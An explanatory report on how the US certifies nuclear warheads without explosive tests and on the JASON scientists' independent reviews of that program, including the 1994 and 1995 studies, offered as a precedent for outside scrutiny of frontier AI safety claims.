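# JASON reviews of the US nuclear stockpile as a precedent for classified technical certification

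## How US nuclear warheads are certified without nuclear tests

The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992, but every year officials tell the President whether the warheads in the stockpile are safe and would work. Before 1992, they relied heavily on test explosions. Now three government weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, take old warheads apart and inspect them, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, simulate the weapons on computers and review the records of past tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, runs this program, which is called stockpile stewardship.

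Since the 1990s the government has repeatedly asked JASON, an independent group of mostly academic scientists, many with security clearances, whether the laboratories' reasons for confidence are sound. The laboratories designed the weapons they vouch for, and secrecy keeps most other scientists from checking their work. JASON gives advice but does not certify warheads. The reviews are of some interest as a precedent for frontier AI, because the companies that train frontier models make safety claims under partly similar conditions and hold much of the evidence themselves.

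### What a warhead is

*Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, defines a warhead as a nuclear explosive package plus the nonnuclear components that control its use, arming and firing. A weapon is a warhead with added parts such as fuzes, batteries and, for a missile, a reentry body. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive packages. Sandia designs most of the other components and fits the parts together.

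A modern nuclear explosive package has two stages, called the primary and the secondary. Chemical explosives compress the primary's plutonium core, known as the pit, and start a nuclear reaction. The energy from the primary then sets off the secondary. If the primary releases too little energy, the secondary will not work, so much of the debate about old warheads is about primaries and their pits.

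Engineers can test a warhead's battery or fuze repeatedly, but the nuclear explosive package is harder to test because its parts interact nonlinearly, within a very short time, and at extreme temperatures and pressures. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) concludes that only a nuclear explosion can test some portions of the package.

### How testing ended

The United States adopted a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992. The next year the President and Congress directed the Department of Energy to set up stockpile stewardship. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a "true zero yield" test ban, which would forbid even very small nuclear explosions. *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* (Florick 1996), a study by an Air Force officer who thought the ban should allow small tests, lists the safeguards that Clinton attached. They included the stewardship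 program, modern laboratories and a basic capability to resume testing. Under the last, Safeguard F, the President would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to leave the treaty if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense told him that confidence in a weapon depended on a nuclear test.

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate in 1997. The Senate rejected it in 1999, but the moratorium on nuclear testing continued as national policy.

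Nobody knew at the time whether stewardship would be good enough, and some of the officials in charge of it said so. At an October 1997 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), Senator Thad Cochran read out remarks that senior laboratory and Energy Department officials had made to committee staff. One had asked, "How do we know that we have failed?" and added that there was no acceptable answer yet. James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of both Defense and Energy, told the hearing that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline over the decades, and that stewardship could slow the decline but not prevent it.

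Schlesinger also objected to the question the government had put to the laboratories. It had asked how best to sustain confidence in the weapons without tests. Had it asked how to get the most confidence, the answer would have been periodic tests. A sincere and competent answer to the narrower question can be mistaken for an endorsement of the whole policy. Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, had acknowledged in an opening statement, before Schlesinger testified, that there were no guarantees. For Levin, the issue was whether the safeguards, including the ability to test again, made it reasonable to rely on stewardship.

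Schlesinger expected it to take more than a decade to judge the program. The laboratory directors have given their judgment every year since 1996, according to Goodman and Mallin, two former US officials writing in the *Foreign Service Journal* in 2026. That record is good evidence that the people closest to the weapons have stayed confident, but weaker evidence that they are right, because no nuclear test has checked their judgment.

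### Where the moratorium stands now

The treaty has still not entered into force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that 179 countries had ratified it by September 2026. Nine countries whose ratification the treaty requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A worldwide network of monitoring stations operates provisionally, but the treaty's short-notice inspections cannot begin until it takes effect. Only North Korea has openly conducted nuclear tests since 1998, most recently in 2017.

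The US position on nuclear testing became much less settled in late October 2025, when President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" (Deep Cuts, *Preserving the Test Moratorium*, 2026). The order seemed odd because NNSA, not the Pentagon, is responsible for warheads and any test of them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then played down the order, saying the tests would be "systems tests" of a weapon's other parts, with no nuclear explosion.

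Other officials have since suggested that the United States might resume explosive tests. Thomas DiNanno, Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, told the UN Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that by "equal basis" the President had meant secret Russian and Chinese tests that produce a nuclear yield (quoted in Schneider, *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, 2026). Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said that the United States "will return to testing" (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). In August, Yeaw defended preparations for explosive tests (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026). In October, the US mission to the United Nations issued a notice that called the norm against testing "an illusion" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon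 States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026).

So far the threat has not been carried out. NNSA (2026) announced that the explosion it set off in Nevada on September 30, 2026 was chemical and was meant to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield tests. On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

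Resumed tests would probably change little for certification if "equal basis" means what the officials suggest. Their case rests on parity with rivals rather than doubt about the warheads. The Hoover Institution takes the phrase to mean yields up to those that Russia and China have reached. The US government puts the yield of the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 at 10 tons, though seismic data on the event are inconclusive, as Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, pointed out in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Schlesinger argued in 1997 that tests at "very low yields" would help sustain confidence in American warheads, but he meant 1 to 2 kilotons, at least a hundred times the yield of the alleged Chinese test. Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA, holds that tests as small as the alleged ones would provide some additional information but that stewardship does not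 need them. Goodman and Mallin add that the directors had completed their latest yearly certification on September 22, 2025, five weeks before the President's post.

### What a thousand explosions left unanswered

The United States conducted about 1,000 nuclear tests before the moratorium, according to GAO's round figure. Kimball puts the number somewhat higher, at more than half of a world total above 2,000. The archive from these tests is large, but it does not settle whether a warhead can be certified.

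GAO found that only a few US nuclear tests collected data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the nuclear explosive package. A test could show that a design worked without showing how close it had come to failing, or which part had come closest. Designers who had seen many tests succeed used their judgment to fill much of this gap, but they have been retiring. Their successors have to extrapolate from other physical phenomena, and need methods they can explain to someone who lacks the same experience.

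Age is another difficulty. Designers meant most American warheads to last about 20 years, and for decades new models replaced old ones before decay became a pressing concern. Florick put the average age of the stockpile at 13 years in 1996 and expected it to reach 20 in 2004, when the oldest weapons would be 35. The archive therefore contains little direct evidence about warheads as old as those now in service. Replacing parts does not fully solve this, because a new part is rarely an exact copy. As Schlesinger told the Senate, suppliers close, materials and production methods change, and environmental rules forbid chemicals used in the original process.

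The United States never ran enough nuclear tests to establish warhead reliability statistically, as Schlesinger conceded even while arguing for more tests. A general calculation, using no weapons data, shows how many would be needed. If trials are independent and a device passes all *n* of them, claiming with 95 percent confidence that it works at least 99 times in 100 requires 0.99 to the power *n* to fall below 0.05, which takes about 300 straight successes. Ten straight successes are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a failure rate of roughly one in four. A thousand tests spread over five decades and many designs could not provide runs of 300 for each warhead type. Certification rested on physical understanding and expert judgment even when testing was routine, and the moratorium removed the strongest check on that judgment.

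The old tests still matter because the laboratories check their computer models against them. A model that cannot reproduce a past explosion is wrong somewhere. But a model that matches the test of a new warhead may still be wrong about an old one, in part because, as Schlesinger observed, a sound weapon can be modeled as if it were symmetrical, while decay is not symmetrical. In 1997 he thought that computers would be unable to handle the full three-dimensional problem even after large improvements. Computers are far more powerful now, but there are still no full-scale tests of aged warheads to compare the results with.

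### Certification and the yearly assessment

People often use "certification" to mean two things. In the strict sense, according to GAO, the laboratory directors certify a warhead once, when they establish that it has the characteristics the military asked for (its yield, for example), can withstand the conditions it will meet between storage and target, and fits its missile or aircraft. It then stays certified until someone decertifies or retires it. The yearly process assesses whether each warhead type still meets the standards of its original certification. Clinton called this assessment "certification" when he ordered it in 1995, and people still use the word that way.

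Certified warheads can still have known flaws. In a later report, GAO counted 52 limitations that NNSA had identified across the stockpile, including problems with reliability, delivery, and detonation safety in abnormal conditions.

Congress made the yearly assessment a legal requirement in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003. GAO studied the 2005 and 2006 cycles and found that each took about 14 months and produced seven types of report. First, technical staff at Sandia and at whichever of the other two laboratories is responsible for the nuclear explosive package write an assessment report for each weapon type, which goes through three to five drafts. The report draws on surveillance, in which technicians pick weapons from the stockpile at random, take them apart and test them. If they find something troubling, they formally investigate its cause and extent. The report gives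 the expected yield and its uncertainty, using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares a warhead's distance from failure with the possible error in the estimate. It also repeats the latest reliability figure, which is the probability that the weapon achieves its specified yield at the target. The other laboratories and NNSA comment on the drafts. Under NNSA's instructions, the reports should not become platforms for advocating particular upgrades or facilities.

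Each laboratory then has a red team, a group that challenges the technical case. The law requires these teams, with members from all three laboratories, so Livermore people examine Los Alamos work and vice versa. They can question employees without telling management first, and some are retirees, which officials believe helps keep them independent. But they have no separate budget and cannot run experiments or gather their own data, so they depend on the people who made an argument to fill any gaps they find in it. At Los Alamos, the red team's findings went only to the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely among staff.

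Each of the three directors uses all this to write a personal assessment of the stockpile's safety, performance and reliability, due by December 1. The director must state whether any problem requires a nuclear test, name tests that would be useful even if not necessary, judge whether the scientific tools are adequate, and summarize the red team's findings.

The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for using strategic nuclear weapons, submits a separate assessment by the same date and also judges whether the stockpile is militarily effective. The commander relies largely on a team of advisers called the Strategic Advisory Group Stockpile Assessment Team (SAGSAT). Every June, SAGSAT brings the laboratories, NNSA and the armed services together for about a week. It then states how confident it is in each warhead type, whether it sees a case for a nuclear test, and where it disagrees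 with the laboratories or NNSA. Its members know the subject very well. Most are retired from the laboratories or the military, or have held posts with large defense contractors.

The reports go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy and Defense Departments. The council also receives a technical report on each weapon type from a working group of the two departments. It adds an executive summary and a joint letter for the two Secretaries to sign. By law, the Secretaries may not change what the directors and the commander wrote. The package must reach the President by March 1, and the President must send it to Congress, with any comments, by March 15.

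The rule against alteration seems to preserve disagreements that might well have been lost if everyone had been required to agree on one text. The summary sent in March 2006 recorded that the Los Alamos and Livermore directors disagreed about the adequacy of their scientific tools, and that the directors and the commander of Strategic Command differed on the long-term need for nuclear tests.

Officials told GAO that if a weapon needed a nuclear test, they would notify the Secretaries, the President and Congress at once rather than wait for the annual package. They would first consider replacing components, refurbishing the weapon, retiring some of the stock, or granting an exception to the military requirement. The last option means that a warhead can continue to meet its requirements partly because the requirements have changed. Preparing a test could take 18 months or more.

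Responsibility in this chain is personal and easy to trace. Each director answers for one laboratory's judgment, the commander for the military's, and the two Secretaries for the conclusions they send to the President. The President decides whether to test again. The reviewers built into the process are either employees of the three laboratories or, for the most part, people who have long worked in the same small community. They know enough to catch technical errors but are less likely to notice an assumption that the whole community shares.

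JASON contributes from outside the certification chain, through studies that sponsors order. It writes none of the seven types of report and signs nothing that the President receives. The officials in the chain remain responsible for the warheads whatever JASON concludes.

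## Who the JASON scientists are and who commissions their reviews

JASON has about 70 members, who advise the government for part of each year, mainly in summer. They choose their own colleagues, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation manages their travel, contracts and secure offices. JASON reviews a warhead only when an agency such as NNSA requests a study or Congress orders one, and the study has funding.

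### How the group began and who belongs to it

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the physicist John Wheeler and others tried to create a full-time organization for military research, but few of their colleagues were interested. Separately, Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner proposed a group whose members could work on national security without giving up their academic jobs, according to Physics Today's *The Jasons*. They won Pentagon money for a summer of work. "They just formed themselves, back in 1960," said Ann Finkbeiner, who wrote a history of the group, in a radio report that WAMC carried in April 2019. Goldberger's wife, Mildred, suggested the name, which refers to the hero of Greek myth and is not an acronym, despite the capitals.

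Counts of the membership differ. The Nautilus Institute gave 50 for 2002, and Physics Today's *Exploring JASON's past, present, and future* (2011) gave 30 to 40. A Pentagon notice of May 2026, listed in the HigherGov contract database as *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gave about 70. The counts may differ partly because of who is considered active. Gerald Joyce, the biochemist who was about to take over as chair in 2011, said attendance was the group's biggest challenge because many members had other obligations and came only occasionally. The founders wanted members to keep their jobs, which leaves them less time for JASON.

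Members hold security clearances, which Russell Hemley, the chair in 2019, said let them work on any problem. A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but the agency that holds the information still decides what that person needs to know.

JASON's existing members choose new ones. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then held JASON's contract, wanted the group to admit three people it had chosen. The members refused, and in March DARPA ended the 42-year relationship. By June JASON had a new contract with the office that oversees DARPA. The Defense Department supplied $1.5 million a year at the time, less than the $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies, but it could endanger all of JASON's work because the other sponsors' money passed through its contract.

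Because JASON's members choose new members themselves, no official can pack the group with political allies, as the first Trump administration did with the Defense Business Board, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020). But members also tend to choose people like themselves. JASON had existed for more than two decades before its members invited a woman, Claire Max, to join in 1983.

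Agencies pay JASON's scientists through MITRE. In 2020, for example, NNSA's contract with MITRE covered JASON personnel and the expenses of their studies, Defense Daily reported. The contract notices don't break out individual members' pay. Under the 2014–2019 contract, MITRE received $34.4 million for all of JASON's sponsors combined, or about $7 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*.

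### From the study charge to the public summary

MITRE holds an umbrella contract with the Pentagon that does not itself fund research. An unnamed official explained to Aftergood (2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*) that each study is a task order under that contract, in effect a small contract, and that any government agency can open one. NNSA, the CIA, the Census Bureau and the Department of Agriculture have all sponsored JASON studies.

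JASON's study of aging plutonium, completed in March 2026, is a recent example. Congress ordered it in the energy and water spending act for fiscal year 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*. Every study has a charge, the written questions that set its scope. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) describes this study's charge as a mandate to evaluate "the status and future outcomes of research" on how long pits last. That wording covers a research program and what it may find, but not how many new pits the country should build.

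Most of the evidence came from the organizations under review. JASON lists information from the weapons laboratories, a Nuclear Weapons Council planning document, and reports by NNSA's own advisory committee. In a typical study, laboratory scientists brief the members in person and take questions, and the members then analyze the material among themselves.

They do much of this during about six weeks each summer in La Jolla, San Diego. The Pentagon also expects MITRE to host at least four meetings a year and to provide classified rooms, communications and computers. The plutonium report is numbered JSR-25-03, so it probably belonged to the 2025 round of studies. Only some members work on any one report; for example, seventeen wrote a 1994 study of stockpile stewardship.

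MITRE coordinates the final report for the sponsor, which controls it from then on. JASON's two-page summary of the plutonium study is dated March 25, 2026. NNSA released the summary on August 7 and withheld the rest of the report.

Sponsors can also order something shorter, called a letter study. The group's previous report on pits, in November 2019, was one of these.

### What the reviewers can insist on

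JASON has been written into federal law since December 2019, when Congress included a section on the group in a defense authorization act. That section, *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), directs the Secretary of Defense to "seek to engage" the members and to make them available to other agencies. It gives them no right to documents, data or interviews. A cleared member can ask a weapons designer a hard question in a briefing, but if the laboratory has never done the calculation needed to answer it, or NNSA decides that the member does not need to see that calculation, the members can only report that the evidence is missing.

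In this respect they are worse placed than the laboratories' red teams, which can at least question employees directly.

JASON's recommendations do not bind anyone, however firmly the members word them. In 2026 they wrote that some statistical analyses of old data were "difficult, and risky" and must go through rigorous outside peer review before officials rely on them, but NNSA decides whether that review happens. The members do control who joins the group and what its reports conclude. A sponsor can suppress a report it dislikes more easily than it can get the members to rewrite it, though suppressing it is harder when Congress ordered the study.

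### The dispute over independence

Greg Mello, a disarmament campaigner in New Mexico, argued in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995) that nobody could consider JASON independent. He was writing about the 1994 study of stockpile stewardship, a program then in its first year.

One concerned the charge, in which the Energy Department asked JASON to judge the program by its contributions to science and national goals, to skills at the laboratories and nationwide, and to confidence in the stockpile without nuclear tests. Almost any large research program contributes something to each of these. The department did not ask which of the proposed machines were necessary, how to rank them, whether they were worth their cost, or whether a cheaper program of inspecting and rebuilding warheads would do. JASON endorsed most of the new facilities, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant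 laser, but in Mello's reading never explained why the stockpile needed them. The department liked the draft so much that by October 1994 it was looking forward to reprinting the study for wide distribution.

This complaint is convincing, partly because JASON printed its assignment in the study's abstract, where any reader can check it. It also does not depend on Mello's politics, since Schlesinger, who wanted tests to continue, had the same objection to the question put to the weapons laboratories. But a narrow assignment did not stop the members from raising other matters. They proposed declassifying many technical details of the program, and a senior declassification official at the Energy Department strongly disagreed. They could also have commented on cost but, as Mello noted, they did not.

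Mello's other complaint was that many of the 17 authors had worked, or still worked, for institutions that received substantial funds from the Energy Department. The study's chairman, Sidney Drell, worked at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, which got about $180 million a year from the department. Mello thought that people find it hard to be dispassionate when the funding of an institution they have given their careers to could be at risk, but he did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

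I̶t̶ is harder to say how much this mattered.

The accelerator was used for particle physics rather than weapons work, so a verdict on stewardship was unlikely to decide its budget, though the Energy Department funded both. A rule against such ties would also exclude many of the people best able to follow an argument about plutonium, because the department is the largest federal funder of the physical sciences in the United States.

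Access raises a similar problem, because no one can test secret evidence without seeing it, and the government decides who sees it. Mello conceded that he lacked JASON's access to classified information, but added that officials always carefully selected what its members saw. He could point out contradictions in the public report but could not check the physics behind it. He did not question the authors' technical qualifications.

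JASON's defenders make a fairly modest case. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2020 that expertise and independence did not guarantee that the members would be right, but did offer an integrity increasingly rare on government panels. Hemley pointed to the range of disciplines in the group and the originality of its answers. The headline on Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, called the members the world's most independent defense science advisers, but this compares them with other advisers, many of them appointed by officials.

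The ties seem tolerable when the members are judging whether measurements support a conclusion about a warhead, but they are more troubling when the members are judging whether the department should get a new machine. Outside physics, the members may have no special authority. A campaigner once asked Drell what data supported the view that the National Ignition Facility need not compromise American commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Drell replied that there were none and that the members had relied on their own judgment.

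Bias can also come from the members' own convictions. In 1967 four JASON scientists wrote a study that warned against using tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. One of them, Steven Weinberg, later admitted that they had more or less expected this conclusion from the start, and that he would not have helped write the study otherwise. The study may well have been right, but no rule about funding would have revealed that expectation.

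### How JASON lost its contract in 2019

The Pentagon's five-year contract with MITRE was due to expire on March 31, 2019. Officials had started work on a replacement the previous November and had already asked for bids, but on March 28 a contracting officer told MITRE that there would be no new contract. According to *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (Hilton, 2019), the reason was that the Pentagon's research and engineering office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare, and a new umbrella contract for a single study made no economic sense.

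That explanation left out the other agencies that used the contract. *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save JASON advisory group* (Mehta, 2019) reports that NNSA alone was planning three studies, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear detonations and plutonium aging. Asked about the decision at a House hearing on April 9, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, then head of NNSA, could say only that she had asked her staff to find out more.

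A Pentagon spokesperson said that the office "has not terminated its contract" with MITRE, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019). This was technically true, because the Pentagon had let the contract run out and then offered to extend it for the one study it wanted. The extension did not help anyone else who wanted a study. The official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know the reason for the decision, and the research and engineering office refused to discuss it. It is therefore unclear whether the office's head, Mike Griffin, disliked JASON's advice or did not want to pay for it.

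NNSA stepped in on April 25 with a plan to take over the contract. On May 3 members of Congress from both parties and both chambers wrote that they welcomed NNSA's help but that JASON needed a permanent solution, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In June NNSA gave MITRE a noncompetitive contract of about eight months for the three studies, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23*. NNSA extended the arrangement in January 2020 and then planned to keep JASON working for another year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA to Contract for More JASON Work by April*.

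The rescue put JASON in an awkward position because, for more than a year, the group depended on an agency for its survival while reviewing that agency's weapons program. The 2019 letter report on pits dates from this period.

Congress responded in the defense act of December 2019, which directed the Pentagon to seek a new arrangement within 120 days, under an office other than the one that had dropped the group. An agency that commissions a study must pay the study's full cost, including a share of JASON's overhead. The Secretary of Defense can terminate the arrangement only after sending Congress a report on the likely effects and on other sources of comparable advice, and then waiting 180 days.

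These protections have gaps. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in the next budget, and the House had to add $3 million for overhead. The waiting period applies when the Secretary terminates the arrangement, but in 2019 the Pentagon denied terminating anything. The rule may not apply if officials let another contract expire.

### The group's position in 2026

JASON returned to a Pentagon contract in February 2021, again through MITRE, the only bidder. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010* gives the original ceiling as about $47.0 million and lists plutonium aging among the study topics. By March 2026, orders under the contract totaled $52.3 million. The Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) decided that month it had to raise the ceiling, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026).

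Demand for the group's work therefore looks healthy, but its contract again came up for renewal in 2026. The Pentagon extended the period for placing new orders from March 31 to August 27. In May it began looking for an organization to manage JASON after that date, intending to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centers because of the "need for unbiased research." It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since signed a successor contract. Without one, an agency could not open a new study by the usual route, though a separate one-year order for managing the group, worth up to $7.0 million, runs until the end of February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026).

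### Other bodies that review NNSA's work

NNSA also gets outside advice or scrutiny from its own Advisory Committee on Nuclear Security, the National Academies (private institutions that advise the government on science), and GAO.

| Body | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Existing members | The agency that orders the study | The sponsoring agency |
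| NNSA's advisory committee | The Energy Department | NNSA | NNSA, within federal disclosure rules |
| National Academies | The Academies | Usually the agency that asks for the study | The Academies, after a security review |
| GAO | GAO, from its own staff | Congress | GAO, after a security review |

A sponsor's control over JASON's reports extends to unclassified ones. The Department of Agriculture once refused to release an unclassified JASON study of crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations.

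The National Academies partly guard against the kind of tie that worried Mello by screening committee members for conflicts of interest and publishing the proposed names so that outsiders can object. Outsiders have less chance to object to JASON members, because few of them identify themselves publicly.

GAO is the least dependent on NNSA. It has a legal right to agency records, and NNSA does not pay for its work. It also publishes unwelcome findings promptly. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), published in February, put the cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects at $4.8 billion, up from $2.1 billion in 2023, and assessed what NNSA had done about earlier recommendations. But GAO's staff are mainly auditors and analysts, and much of their work on NNSA concerns costs, schedules and management.

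Three of these bodies have reviewed NNSA's ten-year plan for research on aging pits. The advisory committee reported on it to NNSA, and GAO published a report on it in February 2024, which appears in Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents* (2026). Congress still wanted JASON's opinion, and JASON used the advisory committee's reports as part of its evidence.

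## The 1995 review of whether warheads still needed nuclear tests

In 1995, while the government was deciding what kind of test ban to seek, the Energy Department asked JASON whether American warheads still needed nuclear tests. Several of the panel's scientists had reviewed stockpile stewardship in 1994. A week after the panel's conclusions became public, President Clinton chose to seek a ban on tests of every size.

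### The 1994 study of stewardship

Drell, Callan and colleagues (1994) concluded in *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* that a strong stewardship program was essential to confidence in the warheads under a comprehensive test ban. They thought the program need not encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons if the Energy Department ran it with restraint and openness.

The reviewers endorsed most of the machines the department wanted, as Mello complained. They proposed adding a second X-ray arm, at about $37 million, to a facility under construction at Los Alamos. But they wanted to postpone decisions on a machine called Jupiter and on a more advanced X-ray facility that would cost $400 million. They also advised the laboratories to analyze a statistically significant share of the warheads they were dismantling, and to archive the records of past tests before the designers retired.

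The study also considered hydronuclear tests, in which the nuclear yield equals at most a few pounds of TNT. The members judged that these would add very little, and that an underground program in Nevada could hurt American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They wrote, "On balance we oppose hydronuclear testing." In a footnote, however, they admitted that the consequences of going ten years without underground tests were hard to foresee. If the country had to test again, it would most likely need much larger explosions.

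### The panel and its question

By mid-1995 the nuclear powers were negotiating a comprehensive test ban but had not agreed which tests, if any, it would allow. The American position would have allowed hydronuclear tests of up to 4 pounds. According to press reports that Senator Richard Bryan cited in the Congressional Record (1995), Britain wanted up to 100 pounds, Russia 10 tons, and France 100 to 200 tons. Some in the US government and Congress argued for tests of several hundred tons or more. The Energy Department asked JASON how much tests of various sizes would help maintain confidence in the stockpile, as panel member Richard Garwin recalled in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (1995).

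The resulting study, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), *Nuclear Testing*, lists fourteen people on its title page. Sidney Drell again chaired the group. Four others had spent long careers at the weapons laboratories. Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos had designed primaries, John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos had designed secondaries, and Robert Peurifoy, a retired vice president of Sandia, had overseen parts such as arming and firing systems. The rest, mostly university physicists, were John Cornwall, Freeman Dyson, Douglas Eardley, Richard Garwin, David Hammer, Robert LeLevier, Marshall Rosenbluth, Jeremiah Sullivan and Fredrik Zachariasen. Garwin, who worked for IBM, had helped design the 10-megaton device that the United States tested in 1952.

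The veterans knew which questions to ask, though some of them may have been judging warheads they had worked on. Eight of the fourteen had also signed the 1994 study, so they had already opposed hydronuclear tests in print.

The panel examined every warhead type that the United States planned to keep (Florick lists seven). It reviewed how the laboratories had developed, tested and certified each type, and looked for signs of aging. It also reviewed each type's performance margin, which it defined as the gap between the lowest yield expected from the primary and the lowest yield needed from it.

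The 1995 review assumed that the United States would keep a credible nuclear deterrent, keep trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and not develop new warhead designs. The last assumption made the question much easier, because the laboratories would only have to maintain designs they had already tested.

### What tests of each size would add

The panel had high confidence in the existing warheads, based on 50 years of experience and the archive of past tests, which included about 150 tests of modern types from the previous 20 years.

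The review then examined what more testing would contribute. A primary reaches its full yield only if its "boost gas" ignites, so the value of a test depended largely on whether it was large enough to ignite the gas.

| Size of explosion | What the panel thought it could offer | The panel's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that do not reach criticality (no self-sustaining chain reaction) | Better understanding of how weapons materials behave | Useful, and a treaty should allow them |
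| Hydronuclear tests, under 4 pounds | At best, confirmation that an accidental detonation of the high explosive at one point would produce no detectable nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | A look at parts of the fission process before boosting | A partial and possibly misleading guide to performance |
| Up to 500 tons | Study of boost gas ignition and initial burn | Some long-term value, but only if the tests continue |
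| Above about 10 kilotons | Certification of a repair to a very serious fault | Possibly necessary after such a fault, which the panel did not expect |

The panel contradicted Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, on hydronuclear tests. In May 1995 the laboratory had given senators a written plan to gather hydronuclear data on every type of weapon in the stockpile. The panel replied, in effect, that such tests require changes that "drastically alter the primary implosion," and that nobody had made a persuasive case that the tests could detect small changes in margin.

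Tests of up to 500 tons were harder to assess. Their supporters told the panel that the laboratories could extrapolate from such a test to gain some confidence in the full yield of an identical primary. If aging forced the laboratories to rebuild a primary, they could check the new version this way.

The panel took this argument seriously, but the rebuilt primaries that would need testing did not exist yet. It concluded that a few more years of tests could improve the theory and the computer codes but would not directly show whether weapons made later were reliable. To be of real use, the tests would have to continue indefinitely, and a treaty that allowed this would limit the size of tests without banning them. This reasoning counted against a final series of up to 15 tests, a compromise that American law then permitted.

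The panel saw some technical value in 500-ton tests but gave them a lower priority than stewardship and larger margins. It said the government must weigh that value against the tests' cost and their effect on nonproliferation. Its public summary contains no separate verdict on tests of 1 to 2 kilotons, the size Schlesinger recommended two years later.

Past faults were another reason to doubt that the country could do without tests. Senator Jon Kyl cited an estimate from Livermore that a third of the designs that entered the stockpile between 1958 and 1987 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of these cases, testing had also revealed the problem. The panel reviewed the faults of the types that were to stay in the stockpile and blamed most of them on incomplete or inadequate design work, some of it done with less knowledge and weaker computers. It was persuaded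 that the laboratories had corrected the faults.

This is a fairly good reason to expect faults to turn up less often than before, since a design that no longer changes should have fewer design errors left to find. It is less reassuring about undiscovered errors, because testing had been the main way to find them.

### What lasting confidence would require

The panel thought confidence in the warheads could stay high for several decades, but only under conditions that would apply whether or not a treaty allowed small tests. The government would have to steadily support a program that studied the warheads, detected aging early, and repaired or rebuilt what had decayed. It would also need good scientists and factories able to replace aged parts, and laboratory managers would have to reward work that had "lost some of its glamor and excitement."

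Drell and colleagues judged the margin of every warhead type adequate and saw simple ways to enlarge it during routine maintenance. They also warned the laboratories against tinkering, because a change meant as an improvement could make a warhead less reliable. Even if everyone followed this advice, small changes from aging and remanufacture might accumulate over time until margins were no longer adequate.

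Steady support was in doubt almost immediately. Florick wrote in 1996 that the department and the laboratories had planned on $4.0 billion a year for the first ten years, but that the program was $1.1 billion short after three years.

The panel thought that if a fault made officials lose confidence in a warhead type, certifying a repair might require a test that fired the primary at full yield and ignited the secondary. It wanted the test ban to include the usual treaty clause letting a country withdraw when its "supreme national interest" is at stake. It also wanted the United States to declare in advance that it was ready to use the clause if unexpected technical problems arose. On these terms, the panel found its conclusions "consistent with" a treaty of unlimited duration.

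That position was bolder than the 1994 footnote, which expressed doubts about the first ten years. Earlier in 1995 Clinton had dropped a proposal that would have given countries an easy exit from the treaty after ten years, so the panel now had to consider a permanent ban. The withdrawal clause allowed the panel to accept such a ban without claiming to know what condition the warheads would be in decades later.

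### How the summary became public

The panel had agreed on its conclusions by July 16, the fiftieth anniversary of the first nuclear test. Over the next few weeks Drell briefed senior civilian and military officials, including the leaders of the three weapons laboratories, and they received copies of a four-page summary. The summary was unclassified, but the Energy Department still owned it and had not cleared it for release, according to Garwin.

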